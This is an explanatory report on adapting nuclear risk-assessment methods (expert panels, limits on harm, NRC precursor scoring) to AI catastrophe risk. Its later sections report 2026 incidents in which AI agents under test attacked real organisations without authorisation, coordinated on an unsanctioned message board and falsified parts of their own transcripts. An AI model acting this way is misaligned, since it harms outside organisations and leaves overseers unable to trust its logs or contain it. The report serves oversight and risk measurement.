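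Expert panels struggle to keep up with a hazard that changes quickly. A Delphi panel that starts when a new AI system is released may finish three or four months later, after the system's successor has come out. If risk doubled every four months, it would grow by about 80% during a panel lasting three and a half months. To have a new estimate before the risk reached a set limit, analysts would need to start the panel when the risk was at about 55% of that limit.

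Asking some questions in advance can save time. A panel could estimate the effects of several levels of capability before any system reaches them, as SaferAI's did, and state which assumptions about attackers and defences each estimate depends on. Testing a new system and checking those assumptions might then take days or weeks.

### When to ask the experts again

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update AI risk models, but most thought that updates should happen when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Examples of such changes include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. Participants also suggested keeping a register of each risk model's assumptions and the evidence for them, and checking it against threat reports, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems.

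These suggestions need thresholds, or a developer could always decide that a change was too small to matter. A regulator could require a fresh elicitation when any of the following happens:

- A system scores above 80% on a benchmark that the risk model uses, which leaves time to choose a harder one.
- A trial or a real attack gives a result outside the experts' 90% range. If they put the success rate of an attack step between 5% and 20% and a trial finds 35%, they should reconsider that step.
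- A listed assumption fails, for example because a developer releases the weights of a model that the experts had assumed would stay behind a company's safeguards.
- A quick recalculation with new evidence changes the mean by a factor of three, or moves it across a regulatory limit.
- Six months pass without any of these, since gradual changes in attackers' habits may not set off the other triggers.

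The thresholds are debatable, and a regulator should adjust them with experience. The size of the response can also vary, as it does under SSHAC. A small team could check each trigger within a week or two and send only the affected questions back to the experts. A full panel would be needed only when the attack no longer follows the steps in the model, for instance because an AI system now does work that a team of people does in the model.

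## What happens when nothing limits the size of the harm?

Experts have to judge how much harm a catastrophe could do, as well as how often one might occur. For many nuclear hazards, physics sets a limit on severity. An earthquake, for example, can't shake a site harder than the surrounding rock can withstand. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how many people an AI-aided attack could kill, or on how much it could cost.

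### What a physical limit does

The Level 4 earthquake study of Yucca Mountain left out such a limit. When analysts extended the study to shaking with a one in 100 million chance per year, they got a peak ground speed of 13 metres a second and a peak acceleration eleven times that of gravity. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that most qualified seismologists consider such values physically impossible. The values came from the shape of the assumed distribution. A lognormal distribution has no upper end, so the calculated shaking keeps growing as analysts consider rarer events (Baker and colleagues, 2013).

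A limit rules out impossible values. *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain* (2007) calculated that the ground at the underground site could move horizontally at no more than 3.6 metres a second. A limit also gives experts something to reason from. They can test the strength of rock samples, or look for precariously balanced boulders that stronger shaking would have toppled. The boulders show only that such shaking hasn't happened while they have stood there, so it may still be possible.

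Physical limits are disputed. *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion* (Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson, 2004) traces how the proposed maximum ground acceleration rose from half that of gravity in 1965 to as much as twice that of gravity in 1982, roughly in step with the strongest shaking on record. *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain* (Duan and Day, 2010) found that the limit at Yucca Mountain depends on the shape of the fault deep underground and the strength of the shallow rock, both of which are uncertain.

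The dispute matters most for very rare events. At a hypothetical site that Strasser and colleagues describe, moving the cut-off from three to six standard deviations above the average barely changed the hazard at an annual probability of one in 10,000. At one in 10 million or rarer, the cut-off determined the result.

### What could limit harm from AI?

Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but that limit, about eight billion, is 8,000 times the threshold for catastrophe in the Delphi study of 24 risks. The world's total wealth, several hundred trillion dollars, is thousands of times that study's financial threshold. Neither limit would help an expert choose between estimates of a million deaths and a hundred million.

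Wealth limits the harm more tightly when the victim is specific. A small company can't pay a ransom larger than the money it can raise, and the number of small companies is finite.

Computing power limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. If thieves steal a system and control enough chips for 100 copies, they can't use it to run a million attacks in parallel. But as systems become more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, and the limit offers little protection when one copy is enough to help someone build a weapon.

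Time can be a strong limit on harm if defenders respond. Suppose malicious software starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every day. It reaches about 1,000 machines after ten days and a million after twenty, so stopping it on day ten instead of day twenty prevents 99.9% of the infections. Time is one of the more useful limits because defenders can measure their response time in exercises. But it doesn't limit the harm if the attack also disables the response.

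The biology of transmission limits an epidemic. In the simplest model, where people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches a new disease (*z*) satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where *R* is the average number of people whom each case infects at the start. The share is 58% if *R* is 1.5 and 94% if *R* is 3. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, the worldwide maximum is about 47 million deaths in the first case and 75 million in the second. Doubling *R* therefore raises the maximum by only about 60%. The formula sets no limit on the fatality rate, though, and a tenfold increase in that rate would mean ten times as many deaths. An agent that doesn't spread from person to person has a much tighter limit, because it harms only the people whom the attacker exposes.

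The useful limits on harm are therefore specific to each scenario. Experts should state a limit for each one and explain what would have to be true for the harm to exceed it.

### How much the cut-off can matter

A Pareto distribution describes harms in which most events are small and a few are enormous. Suppose the smallest harm is 1, the largest is *H*, and the exponent is 0.5. With this exponent, and well below the limit, harms a hundred times larger are ten times rarer. The mean is

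(√H − 1) / (1 − 1/√H) = √H

Raising *H* from 10,000 to a million raises the mean tenfold, but changes little else:

| | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Chance of harm above 100 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Chance of harm above 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Chance of harm above 10,000 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Mean harm | 100 | 1,000 |

With the higher limit, the 0.9% of events above 10,000 contribute 90% of the mean. A record of 50 events would have a 64% chance of containing none of these events, so even careful analysts could underestimate the mean by a factor of ten.

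This also shows why the world's population is too loose a limit. If deaths followed this distribution, the mean would be about 89,000 deaths per event with a maximum of eight billion and about 2,800 with a maximum of eight million.

The cut-off matters this much only if the tail is heavy. With an exponent of 1.5, raising *H* from 10,000 to a million increases the mean only from 2.97 to 3.00. Nobody knows which exponent, if any, describes harm from AI, so analysts should try several and report whether the answer changes.

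### Cut-offs in current AI models

SaferAI's cyberattack models also have cut-offs, though not physical ones. The models represent each expert's uncertainty about a quantity, such as the damage per attack, with a PERT distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a degree of confidence in that range, and Murray and colleagues fit the end points of the distribution to these answers. The highest value therefore comes from the fitting, and no expert has claimed that greater damage is impossible.

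The shape of a PERT distribution also keeps its highest value close to the expert's range. If a quantity can't be negative, its highest value is at most about 2.2 times the value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For example, if an expert sees a 5% chance of damage above $100 million, a fitted PERT distribution gives no chance to damage above about $222 million. A Pareto distribution fitted to the same estimate, with an exponent of 0.5 and no cut-off, would give a 1% chance to damage above $2.5 billion.

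Ransoms from small companies have a natural limit, so a PERT distribution may be reasonable for them. It is harder to defend for an attack that could spread across an economy. The choice of distribution matters most where there is least evidence, because experts already disagree more about unbounded quantities than about probabilities, and in SaferAI's human panel the tail of the total became heavier as the AI they were asked about became more capable.

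Another problem is that the ranges describe the expert's uncertainty about an average, not how much attacks differ from one another. To estimate the average damage per attack, an expert must account for rare, enormous attacks. In the Pareto example, an expert who had only seen harms below 10,000 might reasonably answer 100 when the true average was 1,000. A facilitator could ask separately how bad the worst attack in a thousand would be, and check whether the stated average accounts for it.

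### Reporting the chance of exceeding a stated harm

Analysts can avoid some of this sensitivity by reporting the probability that harm exceeds a stated level. In the table above, the chance of harm above 100 barely changes with the cut-off, while the mean changes tenfold. Jackson and colleagues list the probability of exceeding a harm threshold within a set time among the outputs that decision-makers need. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y" in annual damage.

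Such claims need careful wording, because SaferAI's published distributions describe uncertainty about the average annual damage. Suppose analysts are certain that an attack has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and that nothing else can happen. The average is then certain to be $10 million a year, even though there is a 0.1% chance that damage in any given year exceeds $1 billion. To estimate that chance, a simulation has to draw the number and size of attacks for each simulated year instead of multiplying averages.

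Exceedance figures also lose their advantage near the cut-off. In the table, the chance of harm above 10,000 is either zero or 0.9%, depending only on *H*. A single threshold also does not distinguish a disaster that kills two million people from one that kills two billion. Reporting several thresholds reduces this problem and produces the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, but the far end of the curve will still depend on judgement.

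### When the list of scenarios has no end

Analysts also need some limit on the number of ways a catastrophe could happen. A PRA is complete if its scenarios cover all of them. Analysts can't prove that a reactor assessment is complete, but physics limits what they have to consider. A core melts when it produces more heat than the cooling systems remove, so analysts can work backwards from a few safety functions. Even an initiating event that nobody listed can melt the core only by disabling those functions. Analysts can still underestimate a common cause of failure, such as the tsunami that flooded backup generators at Fukushima.

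AI catastrophes have no such shared bottleneck. SaferAI's example lists of attackers, targets and types of attack combine into 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks alone. The team modelled nine, favouring attacks that were historically common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. This selection is sensible, but it makes the nine unrepresentative, so nobody can estimate the total by scaling them up. The models also include only economic damage, although an attack on infrastructure could kill people.

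Gaps like these led to the suggestion at Jackson and colleagues' workshop that many current models give only a lower bound. If a regulator's limit is 10 catastrophes in 100,000 years and the modelled scenarios account for four, the system complies only if unmodelled scenarios add no more than six. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts can use established lists of attack methods.

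The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high and no scenario appears twice. Overestimating one attack could more than offset leaving out several others.

### Allowing for what the list leaves out

A systematic search, such as the one that Wisakanto and colleagues organise around a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, should find hazards that a list of familiar scenarios misses. But it can't show how many remain. Two teams searching separately could provide a rough estimate. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, which suggests that about ten are missing. If both teams read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how likely or severe the missing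 hazards are. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system might itself find routes to failure that its designers did not anticipate.

Analysts can instead add an explicit allowance for unlisted scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their category "other". Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks. A regulator might reserve half of the limit above for unlisted scenarios, leaving five catastrophes in 100,000 years for the modelled ones. Little evidence supports choosing half over a tenth or nine-tenths, but the assumption would at least be public and the same for every developer.

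However, a fixed allowance for missed scenarios can reward developers for searching carelessly. A developer that models five scenarios, each with a frequency of one in 100,000 years, just meets the reduced limit. If it searches harder and finds a sixth, it fails, although its system is no more dangerous. The regulator should therefore set a smaller allowance for developers who can show that they searched more thoroughly, and have outsiders check for omissions.

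Another response is to use several models. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where analysts average models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their weights against the weather every day, but analysts of AI catastrophes have no outcomes to check against. Suppose one model puts the risk at one in 100,000 a year and another at one in 1,000. Giving the higher estimate a weight of 1% produces an average of about two in 100,000, while a weight of 10% produces about 11. Whether the system meets the limit of 10 in 100,000 therefore depends on a weight that nobody can test.

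Competing models are more useful for showing which assumptions cause their disagreement. If two estimates differ because only one model includes attacks that spread between companies, experts can directly investigate whether attacks can spread that way.

Averaging also makes sense only when the estimates cover the same scenarios. If one model gives three catastrophes in 100,000 years and another gives five for entirely different scenarios, the figures should be added to get eight, not averaged to get four. Combining models cannot account for a scenario missing from all of them, so at least one team should list its scenarios before seeing anyone else's list.

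## Can near misses supply the numbers that experts cannot?

Near misses can reveal scenarios that nobody had listed, and they happen often enough to count. In 1978 the Lewis review of WASH-1400 urged the NRC to analyse accident precursors using WASH-1400's methods. The NRC began this work as the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, just after Three Mile Island, when it badly wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident.

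### How the NRC scores a near miss

The programme starts from reports that plant owners must file by law, for example when a safety function fails. Inspectors permanently stationed at every plant would notice a missing report, and the penalties for not filing are severe. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute".

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes three stages of review. First, a national laboratory checks 100 to 200 reports a year against a list of criteria, such as a loss of grid power or the failure of a safety system. Reviewers can also keep any event that they judge from experience could have led to core damage. This stage removes about 85% of reports. Next, an analyst examines the rest and discards those that a simple calculation shows to be minor. An analyst then uses a computer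 model of the plant where each remaining event occurred to assess it. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

The calculation treats whatever failed as failed and leaves everything else at its usual probability. In the invented plant from the first section, each of the two emergency generators fails to start 3% of the time, and contaminated fuel stops both with probability 0.001. If both are out, the operators fail to restore power with probability 0.1. If the plant loses its grid connection while one generator is out for maintenance, the other fails with probability 0.031, so the conditional probability of core damage is 0.031 × 0.1 = 0.0031. The event gets that score even if the second generator started at once and nobody was in danger.

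Broken equipment also counts as a near miss, even when no accident sequence has begun. If one generator stays broken for three months, the plant's chance of losing the grid in that time is 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. The probability of core damage is then 0.0125 × 0.0031, or about 0.000039. With both generators working, it would have been about 0.0000025, so the fault added about 0.000036.

An event is generally a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list is from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaks had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel, and debris could have blocked part of the emergency cooling. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at 0.006, or about one in 170. In one annual report, the NRC counted 138 precursors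 in a decade. Most precursors are much less serious than the one at Davis-Besse, and the NRC's list for 2024 includes several faulty emergency generators.

### From scores to a frequency

The simplest way to estimate an industry-wide frequency is to add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years. For the programme's first report, analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 0.0023 severe core-damage accidents per reactor-year, about 46 times the WASH-1400 figure. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave 0.00016, about three times the WASH-1400 figure. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

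Adding up the scores can count the same risk twice. Suppose the invented plant runs for 1,000 reactor-years and loses its grid connection 50 times. With both generators in service, each loss scores about 0.0002, for a total of 0.01, which already covers all the risk from this sequence. But if the generators fail because of existing faults, both are broken for about 0.2% of the time, or two reactor-years. Scoring those periods as well adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01, which doubles the total. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three other estimators, using precursors from 1990 to 1993, to see how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice.

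Gaps in the records push the estimate down. Owners don't usually have to report the failure of one of several parallel safety trains. In 1990 analysts scored 28 precursors but set aside 53 potentially significant events as impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. The selection criteria and plant models have also changed so often that Sattison advises against inferring an overall trend from the reports. The programme excludes security-related reports, so it can't give a frequency for sabotage either. This is the most relevant gap for AI misuse.

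The scores also depend on the plant's PRA, so they can't independently confirm it. But Sattison points out that the PRA model may be inadequate if a noteworthy event fits none of its sequences.

### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI near miss would be an event that completed part of the path to a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, three organisations published counts of one kind of near miss, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) acted on real computer systems without authorisation. All the incidents happened during tests of hacking skill.

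The largest incident occurred while OpenAI was running a benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

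The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

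The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, with internet access that AISI had allowed on purpose. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Staff discovered the problem through a security alert and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

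| Source | Runs or agents in total | Involved in unauthorised activity | Share | Grouped as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Roughly 1–4% | One attack |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | Three incidents |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 actions |

AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic searched every run in which a model could have reached the internet, across many tests, and counted only successful break-ins. AISI ran one difficult challenge with internet access and counted attempts, the most serious of which failed.

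### What 10 in 122 can tell us

AISI's 122 runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval around 8.2% would run from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent runs, it would widen to between about 2.6% and 23%.

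The average also hides large differences between models. Nine of the 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its total of 43 (21%). The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). The remaining five models had none in 44 runs. A different mix of models would have given AISI a different figure.

None of these percentages measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If the 8.2% rate held there, a million agent tasks a day would produce 82,000 runs with unauthorised actions, but AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence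 and finding ways around obstacles. Models can also behave differently in tests, and this may have made them look worse here, because some of Anthropic's models thought real systems were part of the exercise.

A much lower rate could still produce many incidents. If agents carried out a billion tasks a day and overstepped their authority in one in 100 million, there would be ten incidents a day. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks their agents carry out, with which tools and under what supervision. AISI therefore declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

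### What remains for the experts

Better records could replace part of an expert's estimate:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Suppose reliable records showed 20 such incidents a year in ordinary use. Experts would then estimate the chance that an agent gains control of critical systems (say 0.05), that nobody stops it in time (0.02), and that the harm then reaches catastrophic scale (0.01). The result is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 catastrophes a year, or one every 5,000 years.

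That is a narrower task than estimating the whole frequency, because the experts no longer have to guess how often the sequence begins. If their estimates of the total differ by a factor of 10,000, and a factor of 100 comes from disagreement about how often agents overstep their authority, a good count of those incidents would reduce the overall disagreement to a factor of 100. The experts can also reason from a particular case where they know what the agent did, which safeguards it encountered and how long people took to react.

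The NRC's scoring rule would help here too. In the most serious case at AISI, a volunteer maintaining a public software project rejected harmful code from an agent. Although that safeguard worked, the score should include the chance that it could have failed. If such reviewers miss one harmful change in 20, that chance is 5%. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

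Analysts can't determine from incident counts alone how likely an incident is to grow into a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 does, they would need about 3,000 incidents with no catastrophe. The NRC gets the corresponding probabilities for nuclear plants from a detailed probabilistic risk assessment of each plant, but nobody has a tested equivalent for AI agents. Experts would have to estimate the probabilities instead, and revise them as agents become more capable.

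These incidents also bear on only some catastrophe modes. They are evidence about agents that exceed their authority, and perhaps about AI-aided hacking, but not about how often terrorists will attempt a biological attack.

### What useful reporting would require

A count of incidents needs a denominator. This could be the number of runs, but hours of agent activity would be better, since one run may last minutes and another several days. Companies would have to report the denominator separately for each model and for use with and without safeguards. They would also have to say how much of the record they searched, because a company that finds three incidents in a random 5% of its transcripts should expect about 60 in all. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

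The logs need protection from tampering by the AI agents they record. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Nuclear analysts don't have this problem because plant equipment can't alter its own maintenance records.

Companies also need a common definition of an event. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or 700, and AISI's tests as 10 events or 19. An AI regulator could count each connected series of actions once and record its size separately. It should also keep the definition fixed for several years, because otherwise a change in the count may reflect only a change in the definition.

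Companies have reason to fear honest reporting. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects nine, while another has 30 and detects three. If both report everything they detect, the safer company will look three times as dangerous to a regulator or journalist who compares the reports. Sattison says that a precursor programme must deal with fear of repercussions and with trade secrets. METR says that concern that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator could be lenient with companies that report promptly and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment, but it would then need inspectors who could detect concealment.

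METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

### What the law requires in 2026

Laws already in force cover only part of this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm, such as a death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but Anthropic's six runs probably don't. The statute doesn't require AISI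 to report, because AISI doesn't develop frontier models.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss usually does not count. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report the number of runs or hours of use over which incidents occurred.

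Individuals have stronger protection than companies. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should ease fears about trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Outside analysts may then learn roughly how many incidents developers reported, but they will still lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.
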